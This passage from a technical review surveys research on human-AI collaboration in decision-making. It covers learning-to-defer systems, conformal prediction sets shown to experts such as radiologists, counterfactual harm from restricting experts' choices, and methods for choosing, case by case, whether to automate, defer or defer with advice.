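or any higher one. With 199 cases, a 5% limit allows nine forced errors and a 1% limit allows one. Like coverage, the limit applies on average and not to each patient. It also counts every error equally, so an overlooked tumour is no worse than a false alarm.

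The researchers tested this method on the distorted photographs with five classifiers. Every system that removed any labels caused some harm. The cut-offs that gave the highest accuracy exceeded the 1% limit on harm, so a designer would have to accept lower accuracy to stay within it. The researchers confirmed this trade-off for one classifier with answers from people who had used the sets, but relied on simulated choices for the other four.

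Ordinary deferral causes counterfactual harm too. In the worked example of 1,000 chest films, the classifier decided 800 and got 40 wrong. If radiologists would have read 30 of those correctly, the harm is 3% before any radiologist sees a prediction. Displaying the model's label on the 200 deferred films turned another 24 correct answers into errors, which adds 2.4 percentage points. A hospital could therefore use the same measure to compare automation, displayed predictions and restricted sets.

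### When the best set omits the likeliest label

Conformal sets always favour the labels that the model considers most probable, but these are not necessarily the most useful ones for an expert. De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, give an example with three labels, A, B and C, whose probabilities are 40%, 35% and 25%. When the truth is A, the expert picks each label equally often. When it is B or C, the expert is right 60% of the time and otherwise picks A, but never confuses B with C. With the choice model above, accuracy is as follows:

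| Set | Expert's accuracy |
|---|---|
| A | 40% |
| A, B | 41% |
| A, B, C | 49% |
| B, C | 60% |

The best set omits the most likely label, A, because without it the expert can tell B from C perfectly. No conformal set based on the model's ranking can omit A and keep B and C. Despite the improvement, the best set causes counterfactual harm. The expert would have recognised A in a third of the cases where it was the true label, and omitting it turns those cases, 13% of the total, into errors.

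De Toni and colleagues proved that finding the best set is NP-hard, so no efficient method can always find it unless P = NP. They proposed a faster method that builds up sets one label at a time, based on which labels the expert usually confuses. On the photographs with the most distortion, simulated experts were right 60.3% of the time alone, 86.0% with the best conformal sets and 87.4% with the new method. With less distortion, the new method gained at most 0.6 points. These small gains might disappear with real people, since the simulated experts followed exactly the choice model the method assumes.

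### Starting from the expert's own list

*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) combines prediction sets with the expert-first workflow. The expert lists some possible answers, and the AI then removes unlikely ones and adds others. The designer sets how often the AI may remove a true label that the expert listed and how often it must add one that the expert missed. The cut-off for removing labels comes from calibration cases where the expert's list contained the true label, and the cut-off for adding labels comes from cases where it did not.

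On the most distorted photographs, lists of the two labels that people chose most often included the true label 80% of the time. The AI had to keep the true label in 95% of these cases and add it in 70% of the others, which gives a coverage of $0.80\times0.95+0.20\times0.70=90\%$. The final lists averaged 1.49 labels instead of two. Lists made by the AI alone averaged 1.65 labels for about the same coverage. The researchers built the human lists from existing data, so the test does not show how people would write lists for an AI to edit. Someone would also have to choose a final answer from the edited list.

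Experts who get used to the AI may change their lists. They might list fewer diagnoses for the kinds of patient on which the AI does well, for example. New cases would then no longer be exchangeable with the calibration cases, and the guarantee would fail. To deal with this, the researchers also developed a version that adjusts the relevant cut-off after each case:

$$b\;\leftarrow\;b+\eta\,(e-\varepsilon).$$

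Here $b$ is the cut-off for labels that the expert listed, $\eta$ is the step size and $\varepsilon$ is the target error rate. The error $e$ is 1 if the AI removed the true label and 0 if it kept it. With a 5% target and a step size of 0.1, the cut-off rises by 0.095 each time the AI removes the true label and falls by 0.005 each time it keeps it. Nineteen correct decisions therefore cancel one error, which keeps the long-run error rate at 5% however the experts behave.

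*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani et al., 2026) extends this to conversations in which the expert and the AI revise their lists several times. Users can define harm, for instance by counting only cases where the expert listed the true answer in two consecutive rounds. In tests with people solving picture puzzles and in simulated medical consultations, the method kept both kinds of error at their target rates, and changing the targets changed people's accuracy in predictable ways. But the method needs the true answer to each problem before it can adjust, and radiologists often don't get that answer quickly.

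## Conformal prediction sets as optional advice

Experts who are free to answer outside a prediction set can treat it like any other advice. A list of three diagnoses might anchor a radiologist less than a single label, because it names alternatives and shows that the model is unsure. Whether the list also makes the radiologist more accurate is a separate question. Let $c$ be the coverage, $G$ the expert's average gain in accuracy when the set contains the true label, and $B$ the average loss when it doesn't. The overall change is

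$$\Delta=c\,G-(1-c)\,B.$$

Anchoring on a wrong display appears in $B$. Suppose a single label is right on 60% of deferred films, raising radiologists' accuracy by 12 points when it is right and lowering it by 15 when it is wrong. The net gain is 1.2 points. Suppose instead that radiologists see a list with 90% coverage, which raises their accuracy by 8 points when it contains the truth and lowers it by 25 when it doesn't. The net gain is 4.7 points. The list has the larger net gain because it misses the truth on only 10% of films, while the single label is wrong on 40%.

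### Lists of fixed and varying length

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered trial with 450 online participants. Each did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph that appeared for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in a Reddit comment, or saying what type of thing a name in a sentence referred to. A third had no help, a third saw the model's three most likely labels, and a third saw conformal sets with about the same coverage. Participants shown either kind of list knew its coverage and could choose any label.

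The table gives the differences in accuracy between groups, in standard deviations of participants' scores.

| Task | Average length of conformal set | Three labels over no help | Conformal set over no help | Conformal set over three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 0.3 (not significant) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 2.49 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 1.82 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Conformal sets therefore helped more than lists of three on every task. They made people significantly faster only on the names task.

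The last column comes closest to showing the value of varying the length, but the conformal sets were also shorter on average. A follow-up on the emotions task suggests that this mattered. People were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets averaging 2.49 labels, compared with 55.4% for lists of three. When the researchers used a less efficient method that produced sets averaging 2.77 labels, accuracy was 56.9%, which is less than half the original advantage over lists of three. Accuracy at any given length hardly changed, but the less efficient method produced fewer sets with one label, on which people did best.

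Conformal sets improved most on the other two conditions when the set had only one label, which makes it a single prediction. The trial had no group that always saw a single prediction, so it can't show whether sets anchor people less than single predictions do. Its results may also overstate how much sets help on deferred cases, because a rejector usually keeps the cases on which the model is confident, which are the ones with one-label sets, and leaves the expert with the larger sets.

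Participants with conformal sets chose an answer from the set about as often as the set contained the correct answer. On the photographs, for example, they chose from the set 95% of the time, and the sets' stated coverage was 94%. People with lists of three chose from the list 97% of the time. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that the sets' varying length may have shown people when to trust them. The similar percentages are weak evidence of this, since the 5% of photographs on which people chose an answer outside the set may not be the ones where the set lacked the correct answer.

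### Sets compared with a single label

In an early study, Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) compared prediction sets with single predictions and found that people trusted the sets more. The study had only 15 people per group, and the experimenters hand-picked the images. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger study with 600 people, *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. Each person labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 possible labels, with no prediction, a single predicted label, the ten most likely labels or a conformal set. The single label and the list of ten came with the model's confidence scores, but the sets did not.

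Four of each person's photographs resembled the model's training data. The other twelve had heavy blur, snow or frost added, which made them unlike anything the model had trained on. The researchers also classed the photographs as easy or hard by how well the model's probabilities matched the true label.

On easy photographs, all three displays always included the true label, and people did best with fewer options. On distorted easy photographs, accuracy was 89.6% with a single label, 85.7% with ten labels and 79.5% with a conformal set. Accuracy was about ten points lower with the sets than with the single label because people still had to find the true label among the others.

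On hard photographs without distortion, people using the sets were more accurate when the sets were fairly short. With sets averaging eight labels, they were right 74.2% of the time, compared with 64.5% when shown ten labels and 55.6% when shown one, though the uncertainty intervals overlapped. On photographs whose sets averaged about 50 labels, people using the sets were right only 52.8% of the time.

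The hard, distorted photographs most resemble deferred cases. The researchers split these photographs by the size of their conformal sets, which averaged 30 labels in one group and 91 in the other.

| Display | Shorter sets: truth shown | Shorter sets: accuracy | Longer sets: truth shown | Longer sets: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | – | 23.6% | – | 52.2% |
| Single label | 0 of 10 images | 16.9% | 1 of 10 images | 40.9% |
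| Ten labels | 6 of 10 images | 36.3% | 2 of 10 images | 30.1% |
| Conformal set | 9 of 10 images | 45.1% | 9 of 10 images | 51.1% |

Conformal sets nearly doubled accuracy in the first group and made no difference in the second. In the second group, people working alone were already right about half the time, and a list of 91 labels could hardly narrow their search. Zhang and colleagues suggest withholding predictions altogether on images like those in the second group.

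Across all 16 photographs, accuracy was 41% with no prediction, 63% with a single label, 64% with ten labels and 66% with sets. The small advantage for sets depends on the mix of photographs, half of which were hard and three-quarters distorted. With mostly easy photographs, the single label would have given the highest accuracy.

### When the true label is missing

The table also shows how much a display misleads people when it omits the correct label. In the second group, the single label was wrong on nine images out of ten and cut accuracy by 11.3 points, so people must have lost at least 22% of the answers they would have got right alone. The list of ten omitted the correct label on eight images out of ten and cut accuracy by 22.1 points, or at least 42% of those answers. The list lowered accuracy about twice as much as the single label did, even though it included the correct label slightly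 more often.

People also seemed more willing to reject a single label than a list. On the distorted photographs, 3% of people with a single label took every answer from the display, compared with 25% of those with ten labels and 48% of those with conformal sets. Part of this difference arises because a longer list is more likely to include the answer a person would have given anyway. But some people with a single label also said they looked for a better answer when the label was obviously wrong, whereas a list nearly always contains something that looks plausible.

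The conformal sets rarely omitted the true label in this experiment. They kept 90% coverage on the hard, distorted photographs by including many labels, although the conformal guarantee doesn't apply to images so unlike the calibration data. In other samples of distorted images, coverage was nearer 80%. Zhang and colleagues call for a test with lower coverage. Until someone runs one, the best evidence on missing labels comes from ordinary lists.

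Radiologists were also slow to reject a wrong list in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). Each of the 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and a scan, answering in free text. Some had no help, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The ranges in the table depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was right.

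| Display | GPT-4's first choice right | Radiologists gave it when it was right | Radiologists gave it when it was wrong | Accuracy compared with no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | +5.0 points |
| List of five | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% | +2.5 points |
| Reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | +12.2 points |

Only the gain from reasoning was statistically significant. With the list, radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong first choice more than twice as often as with a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it. This can't be the whole explanation, because in three of the seven cases where the first choice was wrong, the right diagnosis was further down the list.

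The size of the difference is uncertain. GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases with the list and five with the single diagnosis, so the two groups did not face the same errors. Some radiologists would also have made the same mistakes without the advice. The lists had a fixed length and no coverage guarantee, so a conformal set that grew with the model's uncertainty might have made the radiologists more cautious.

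No published trial seems to have given clinicians conformal sets and measured their decisions. The closest medical work evaluates the sets themselves. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared sets from three conformal methods with several experts' labels for the same images. The sets reliably contained the true class but often added classes that the experts thought unlikely. A pathologist who regularly saw such classes might learn to ignore the list, or might waste time ruling them out.

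### What a set leaves out

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) objects mainly that a prediction set gives the expert no guidance on how to choose from it. For the film in the previous section, the model gave pneumonia 55%, fluid 30%, collapse 12% and tumour 3%. A film with probabilities of 75%, 12%, 11% and 2% for the same four diagnoses would get the same list of pneumonia, fluid and collapse. If an ultrasound scan is worthwhile whenever the probability of fluid is above 20%, the first patient should have one and the second shouldn't, but a radiologist who sees only the list can't tell the two cases apart.

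Since the designer derives the set from the probabilities, a rational expert who sees calibrated probabilities does at least as well, on average, as one who sees only the set. But real models' probabilities are often poorly calibrated, and Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that the data needed to calibrate them fully grows exponentially with the number of labels. Conformal coverage needs far less data. They also accept that people may not use probabilities as a rational expert would, and that a short list can save someone from considering hundreds of options.

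A second problem arises when the expert has evidence that the model lacks. Suppose a patient's history multiplies the odds of a tumour by 40. If the model put the probability of a tumour at 3%, the history raises it to 55%, but if the model put it at 0.1%, the history raises it only to 4%. The list omits "tumour" in both cases, so the radiologist can't use it to combine the history with the model's evidence. The radiologist could do so with a displayed probability, provided that the two kinds of evidence were independent.

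The coverage figure is also an average, so it can be wrong for a group of patients the expert recognizes. If coverage is only 60% for patients who have recently had surgery, the display still shows 90% for them, even though the radiologist knows which patients they are. The designer can't correct this with a separate cut-off for surgical patients unless the hospital's data record who had surgery.

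These gaps are more serious because of how clinicians say they would use prediction sets. In interviews that Hullman and colleagues cite, clinicians described using a set to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous, or to decide which patients must stay in hospital. Sets with 90% coverage omit the true condition in one case out of ten, which is too often for clinicians to rule out a dangerous condition from the set alone.

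### Equal coverage and unequal help

When the hospital can identify a group with low coverage, the standard remedy is to set a separate cut-off for it. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested the consequences in preregistered trials on three tasks. For each method, they measured how much people's accuracy improved on each group of cases compared with no help, then took the difference between the largest and smallest improvements. Ordinary conformal sets helped some groups more than others, and sets with equal coverage across groups made the difference larger.

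The length of the lists explains this result. The designer has to add labels to raise coverage for groups that are hard for the model, but can shorten the lists for easy groups. People's accuracy depends more on length than on coverage, so it rises for the easy groups and the gap between them and the hard groups widens. Cresswell and colleagues recommend making the lists equally long across groups instead.

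A hospital faces the same trade-off with deferred films. If it sets the cut-off on these films alone, it can restore 90% coverage, but the radiologist gets longer lists that narrow the choice less. If it keeps the lists short, they will omit the true diagnosis more often, and the photograph and radiology experiments suggest that experts are bad at noticing when this happens.

### Sets for cautious decisions

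Defenders of prediction sets reply that many experts aren't trying to do best on average. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, consider someone who wants a guaranteed minimum result with high probability. Let $u(a,y)$ be the value of action $a$ when the truth is $y$. The aim is to choose an action $a(x)$ and a guaranteed value $\nu(x)$ for each case so that

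$$P\big(u(a(X),Y)\geq\nu(X)\big)\geq 1-\alpha,$$

with the average of $\nu$ as high as possible. They prove that a well-designed prediction set contains all the information needed for this. The best rule is to take the action whose worst result, over the labels in the set, is least bad.

Suppose a radiologist has to recommend antibiotics at once or a CT scan first, with these values:

| Action | Pneumonia | Fluid | Collapse | Tumour |
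|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics at once | 10 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| CT scan first | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |

Antibiotics have a higher average value than the scan, 7.48 compared with 6.94, when the probabilities are 55%, 30%, 12% and 3%. If the radiologist has only the list of pneumonia, fluid and collapse, the worst result is 4 for antibiotics and 7 for the scan, so the cautious rule recommends the scan. The radiologist can apply this rule without knowing which listed diagnosis is most likely, which answers the objection that a set gives no guidance.

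Hullman and colleagues agree that this kind of caution may be reasonable in medicine. But the argument is about choosing between actions and doesn't help with choosing a label. If a right label is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, every choice from a set of two or more has a worst result of 0, so the rule can't rank them. The argument therefore doesn't apply to the accuracy scores in the experiments above. The best sets also depend on the values in the table, so a designer who misjudged how bad a missed tumour is would build the wrong sets. Kiyani and colleagues tested their method on medical and recommendation data, but with software following the rule, so it is unknown whether doctors would follow it.

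The guarantee also doesn't account for what the expert knows and the model doesn't. The method by Noorani and colleagues addresses this more directly by having the expert list diagnoses first and the AI edit the list. In the version with several rounds, the designer can set the rate at which the AI must keep a correct diagnosis that the expert has listed at least once. The AI would then usually keep showing a correct diagnosis even if its earlier advice had persuaded the expert to drop it.

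## Choosing for each case whether to automate, defer or defer with advice

A label, a probability or a prediction set can help on some cases and mislead on others, so a system could choose the display case by case, as part of the decision to defer. For each film, the X-ray service would then choose between deciding alone, asking the radiologist without a display, and asking with one of several displays. Let $e_s(x)=P(M(s)\neq Y\mid x)$ be the radiologist's error rate after seeing display $s$, and let $c_s$ be the cost of asking. The lowest expected loss on a film is

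$$\min\Big\{P(h(x)\neq Y\mid x),\;\min_s\big[e_s(x)+c_s\big]\Big\}.$$

Ordinary learning to defer allows only the empty display, $s=\varnothing$, so it needs one error rate for the expert. Here the designer needs one for each display. Some invented accuracies show why the choice of display can't wait until after the decision to defer:

| Film | Model alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with label | Best action if asking is free |
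|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 78% | 84% | Defer with the label |
| B | 70% | 85% | 79% | Defer without it |
| C | 90% | 88% | 89% | Let the model decide |

A standard rejector would compare 80% with 78% and leave film A to the model, although the radiologist would do better after seeing the model's label.

Recorded unaided answers supply only $e_\varnothing$. For a displayed label, they give only limits, which are usually too wide to be useful. In the worked example of 200 deferred films, the model and the radiologist were both right on 80 and both wrong on 40, and only one of them was right on the other 80. If radiologists change an answer only when the model disagrees, they could get between 80 and 160 films right with the label, an accuracy of 40% to 80%. Where the accuracy falls in that range depends on the switching rates, which the records don't contain.

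*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) measured an error of this kind. People who saw no prediction correctly judged 61% of the statements that an AI rated as probably false. People who read that such a statement had a 24% chance of being true judged 73% correctly. A designer who used the unaided answers to estimate accuracy with the prediction would have underestimated it by 12 percentage points.

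### Learning which expert to ask and what to provide

Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, study a system with several experts and several sources of advice, such as retrieved documents or extra test results. For each case, the system chooses one expert and at most one source, before it sees what the source contains. If expert $j$ has an expected error of $e_{jk}(x)$ with advice $k$, the best pair minimises

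$$e_{jk}(x)+\beta_j+\gamma_k,$$

where $\beta_j$ is the expert's fee and $\gamma_k$ is the price of the advice. Advice can help one expert more than another, so the best choice may be an expert who would be weaker without it.

An obvious way to train this system is to learn one score for choosing the expert and another for choosing each expert's advice, then multiply the two smooth losses. Montreuil and colleagues prove that this can lead to the wrong expert, however much data the designer has. Suppose the expected costs are:

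| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Expert 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The best choice is Expert 1 without advice. But with exponential losses, training minimises $ue^{-t}+ve^{t}$ over the advice score $t$, where $u$ is the cost without advice and $v$ the cost with it. The minimum is $2\sqrt{uv}$, which is 0.60 for Expert 1 and 0.40 for Expert 2, so the system chooses Expert 2 and doubles the cost. A smooth loss never gives an option a weight of exactly zero, so bad advice counts against Expert 1 even though the system would never provide it. Similarly, a hospital could send too few films to a radiologist whom the model's label would mislead, even if it never showed that radiologist the label.

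Giving each pair of expert and advice its own score avoids this mistake, but it makes the standard training method noisy when some records lack the advice. If a random quarter of the records include it, the method multiplies their contribution by four and counts the others as zero. The estimated loss therefore depends on how many records happened to include the advice, even if the expert is always right when given it.

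To reduce this noise, Montreuil and colleagues choose one expert without advice as a reference. Every training record contains this expert's answer. Let $p$ be the probability that the reference is wrong. For any other option $i$, let $a_i$ be the probability of an error when the reference is right, and $b_i$ the probability of an error when the reference is wrong. Then

$$P(\text{option } i \text{ is wrong}\mid x)=(1-p)\,a_i+p\,b_i.$$

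If $p=0.2$, $a_i=0.1$ and $b_i=0.6$, the option's error rate is $0.08+0.12=20\%$. The system learns all three probabilities from the features of the case, adds the fees and picks the option with the lowest total. It can estimate $p$ from every record and needs records with advice only to estimate $a_i$ and $b_i$. In this example, with advice on a quarter of the records, the formulas give a variance 19% lower than that of a simple average over the records with advice. This variance is about one-seventh of that under pair scoring, assuming no fees and a cost ceiling of 1.2 in that method.

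For a radiologist who sees the model's label, $a_i$ is the share of correct answers that the label makes wrong, and $1-b_i$ is the share of wrong answers that it corrects. In the 200-film example, the label made 24 of 140 correct answers wrong and corrected 8 of 60 wrong ones, so $a_i=0.17$ and $b_i=0.87$. With $p=0.30$, the error rate is 38%, which matches the 62% accuracy found earlier.

The two tests involved no human experts. The first used two language models and a text classifier to check claims from FEVER, a fact-verification dataset, with retrieved passages as advice. The second used three statistical models to detect fraudulent payments, with further details about the transaction as advice. The reference method had the lowest average loss at every penalty for using advice, but its lead over pair scoring was small. At one penalty setting for each task, its loss was 0.576 against 0.584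 for pair scoring on FEVER, and 0.253 against 0.258 on fraud. The researchers measured these losses on development data that they also used to choose settings, so losses on new data may be slightly higher.

Unlike software, a radiologist can't answer a question without advice and then answer it afresh with advice. Veterinary radiologists who committed to an answer before seeing a model's prediction were less influenced by it, so collecting both answers in one sitting would probably understate the effect of showing the prediction from the start. A hospital could wait several weeks between readings, but that would be expensive.

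### Learning the outcomes once for any cost

The cost of asking an expert also varies. A radiologist's time is worth more on a busy night than on a quiet morning, so a rule trained for one cost may be wrong for another. Gao and colleagues therefore train a single model to predict the outcome of each action, and their system adds the current cost of asking only when it chooses an action. In this *omnimechanism*, an action specifies whether to ask the expert, what to display and how to combine the expert's answer with the model's.

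Suppose the predicted loss on a film is 0.30 if the model decides, 0.22 if a radiologist decides alone and 0.24 if the radiologist sees the prediction. If deferring adds a penalty of 0.05, the system should consult the radiologist without showing the prediction, for a total loss of 0.27. If the penalty is 0.10, that total rises to 0.32, so the model should decide instead, and the system can make this switch without retraining.

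The predicted outcomes only need to give the right average loss for each policy under consideration, even if they are wrong for some films. Gao and colleagues' training algorithm starts by treating all outcomes as equally likely. It then searches recorded cases for a policy and a cost at which the predicted average loss is too far from the true one, adjusts the predictions for the actions that policy takes, and searches again. If no gap exceeds $\varepsilon$, the chosen policy is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best policy in the comparison group, because the predictions can understate the chosen policy's loss by up to $\varepsilon$ and overstate the best policy's loss by up to $\varepsilon$.

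They tested the idea on the 159 radiologists in the experiment described earlier who had read each film only once. For each of two findings, the system could use the probability given by the model, an unaided radiologist or an aided radiologist. They trained a neural network on the outcomes from 259 X-rays and tested its choices on another 65. The score was one minus the distance between the reported probability and the diagnostic standard, and *utility* was this score minus the cost of asking a radiologist. They compared the network's policy with the best single action for all films and both findings.

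| Cost of asking | Chosen case by case | One action for everything | One action for each finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.782 | 0.757 | 0.770 |
| 0.02 | 0.765 | 0.737 | 0.760 |
| 0.05 | 0.742 | 0.733 | 0.745 |
| 0.10 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.733 |

Choosing case by case raised utility by 0.025 when there was no penalty for asking a radiologist and by 0.028 when the penalty was 0.02. The last column, calculated from the published scores for each finding, shows a simpler rule that ignores differences between individual X-rays. The rule uses the model for abnormalities of the heart and central chest at every penalty, and an aided radiologist for airspace opacity up to a penalty of 0.05. Choosing case by case beats this rule by only 0.012 when there is no penalty and not at all when the penalty is 0.05, which suggests that much of the gain didn't require looking at individual X-rays. The rule has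 an advantage because it was chosen using the test results, but it also leaves out unaided radiologists, who might have scored higher still. With only 65 test X-rays, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Whether it was better to show the radiologist the model's prediction depended on the finding. When consulting a radiologist carried no penalty, the policy chose an unaided radiologist for 39 of the 65 films for airspace opacity and an aided one for 22. For abnormalities of the heart and central chest, it chose an unaided radiologist for 4 and an aided one for 47. The preference for unaided reading of airspace opacity agrees with the earlier delegation analysis of the same experiment. But a radiologist reads each film for both findings, and the policy may show one prediction and hide the other. The radiologists in these data saw either all of the predictions or none, so we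 can't tell from their answers how they would respond to seeing only some.

Gao and colleagues' other two experiments relied partly on simulated people. For house prices, the system could use a person's first estimate, use either of two AI predictions, or ask the person to revise the estimate with AI help. Choosing case by case cut the average error from 13.4% to 10.5%, but the system asked for a revision on fewer than 3% of houses. Removing that option hardly changed the error measured on real responses, so the benefit came from choosing between existing estimates, not from a better display. With another random division of the participants, the policy did slightly worse than always using the same AI.

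### Finding the best policy from one curve

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky reduce the number of quantities to measure. Suppose an AI gives a calibrated probability $x$ that a statement is true, and let $V(x)$ be the probability that a person who sees $x$ classifies the statement correctly. If the AI decides alone, its accuracy is $\max\{x,1-x\}$. The system should therefore automate a case when

$$\max\{x,1-x\}>V(x),$$

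and otherwise pass it to a person, with or without the probability.

The same curve predicts accuracy when the system hides the probability. A person who doesn't see it knows only the average for the cases they receive. If half of these cases have a probability of 40% and half have 60%, showing the probabilities gives an accuracy halfway between $V(0.4)$ and $V(0.6)$, while hiding them gives $V(0.5)$. Showing them is therefore at least as good as hiding them when the curve is convex (bowl-shaped), but hiding them is better when it bulges upwards in the middle.

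Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured the curve in July 2024 with 1,501 people, who each judged 30 statements from Wikipedia and could search the web. GPT-4o without web access supplied the probabilities. The curve was approximately convex. People were right 62% of the time when the AI gave a probability of 50%, but they did worse than the AI alone when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%.

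Two months later, the researchers used the curve to predict the results of five policies, and another 2,000 people tried all five:

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without predictions | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
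| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without predictions | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see the probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

The AI alone was right 73.3% of the time, so passing uncertain statements to people helped. Showing them the AI's probability added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. The curve was nearly flat over the uncertain cases, so it made little difference whether people saw 40% or 60%. Even an ideal combination of the AI's probabilities and people's assessments would have reached only 75.3%.

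The policy without predictions also took less human time, averaging about 16 seconds per statement across all statements, compared with 20 seconds when people saw the probabilities. This was partly because it automated slightly more cases. A fact-checking service may value the time saved more than 0.2 points of accuracy.

Showing predictions helped much more when people had to make every decision. It raised accuracy by 3.5 points, and showing three levels worked as well as showing exact probabilities. So a hospital that is not allowed to automate diagnoses could have a good reason to show predictions, even if a hospital with a rejector does not.

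People also put in less effort when the AI looked confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement with a displayed probability of 100% than on one with 50%. Deferral avoids most of this problem because the AI handles the confident cases alone. On statements with a probability between 25% and 75%, seeing the prediction reduced the time by only about a second, which was not statistically significant. Lost effort was also not the main reason people did worse than a confident AI. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with only 0.1 for correcting their neglect of the AI's evidence.

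Exaggerating the AI's confidence would help only temporarily. The curve data suggest that accuracy without any automation would be 74.7% if people took the exaggerated figures at face value. Once people learned what the figures meant, it would fall to 73.3%, below the 73.5% predicted for unexaggerated probabilities.

Advice can add more in other tasks. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) reports a hiring experiment in which about 240 people in each of four groups made 25 decisions with an algorithm's recommendations. Decisions made with ordinary predictive recommendations were no better than those made by people or the algorithm alone. Three other kinds of recommendation, designed to complement people's own decisions, led to significantly better decisions than either alone. The effect of showing recommendations therefore depends on how they are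 designed as well as on the cases.

The gain from deferral also shrinks as the AI improves. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, judged 86.4% of the statements correctly on its own with web access. If people responded to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's, the best policy would still pass 13.9% of statements to people but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. On most of those statements, people would be barely more accurate than the AI.

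### When one curve is enough

The method requires that a display affect people's accuracy only through the probability it conveys. If "probably true" and "70%" both imply a 70% chance, they must have the same effect. A display that covers statements with probabilities of 50% and 90%, averaging 70%, must also have the same effect as one that covers only statements at 70%.

This doesn't require people to be rational. It holds for someone who gives the AI too little weight, as in the log-odds model, if their own evidence is independent of the AI's given the truth. It can also hold for someone who works less when the displayed probability is extreme, provided their effort depends only on that probability.

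The condition can fail when the expert and the model rely on the same evidence. Suppose a radiologist and a model always draw the same conclusion from a film. If both are completely unsure, the model displays a 50% chance of disease and the radiologist is right half the time. Now suppose the model gives the same vague display for two equally large groups of films, one where both are certain of disease and one where both are certain of its absence. This display also implies a 50% chance of disease, but the radiologist is right every time, so no single value of $V(0.5)$ fits both situations.

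In the fact-checking experiment, people's assessments correlated only weakly with the AI's (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones). But people who didn't see the AI's predictions still did 1.6 points better than the curve predicted, probably because the statements the AI was confident about were also somewhat easier for people. A radiologist and a model reading the same film may rely on much more of the same evidence, so a hospital should test the curve's predictions before relying on them.

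### Randomised displays

Gao and colleagues' method needs records of every display on every kind of case. If a hospital has shown predictions only on clear films, its records can't reveal how radiologists would use them on hazy ones. The solution is to choose displays at random with known probabilities. If $\pi(s\mid x_i)$ is the probability of showing display $s$ on film $i$, the hospital can estimate the average accuracy with that display as

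$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\mathbf{1}[s_i=s]\,\mathbf{1}[m_i=y_i]}{\pi(s\mid x_i)},$$

where $s_i$ is the display actually shown and $m_i$ the answer. A film that had a 20% chance of this display counts five times, standing in for similar films that received another one. Rare displays make the estimate unstable. Under Gao and colleagues' lower bound, cutting the smallest display probability from one-third to 5% raises the number of records needed almost sevenfold.

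*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes how to use such data to learn when to provide a recommendation, and points out that simple rules are easier to estimate than flexible ones. Montreuil and colleagues' method also needs the choices of advice to be random or otherwise known, plus the unaided answer on every record. The curve method doesn't need randomised displays, because a system that always shows its probability already supplies the data. But a hospital that shows predictions only on deferred films can't measure the curve for confident predictions. The curve method also relies on the condition about probabilities to predict what would happen if the hospital hid its predictions.

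### Stable behaviour

All three methods assume that experts will behave under the new policy as they did when the data were collected. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A model with a specificity of 77% would be worse than these radiologists at the start of the morning and better by the end. A hospital that showed predictions only later in the morning might mistake the effect of fatigue for an effect of showing the predictions. Mou and colleagues let the rejector use the expert's recent results to follow such changes, but they tested it with simulated experts.

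The policy can change behaviour too. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models judges whose readiness to follow a risk score depends on how often they see one, how often it signals high risk and how often it is wrong. Suppose a judge ignores the score unless it has appeared in more than 60% of past cases. A trial that shows it in half of the cases would find almost no effect, but showing it in every case would change every decision on which the judge and the score disagree. The evidence comes from theory and simulations, so the size of this effect in practice is unknown. A hospital could look for it by showing some radiologists predictions on 20% of deferred films and others predictions on 80%.

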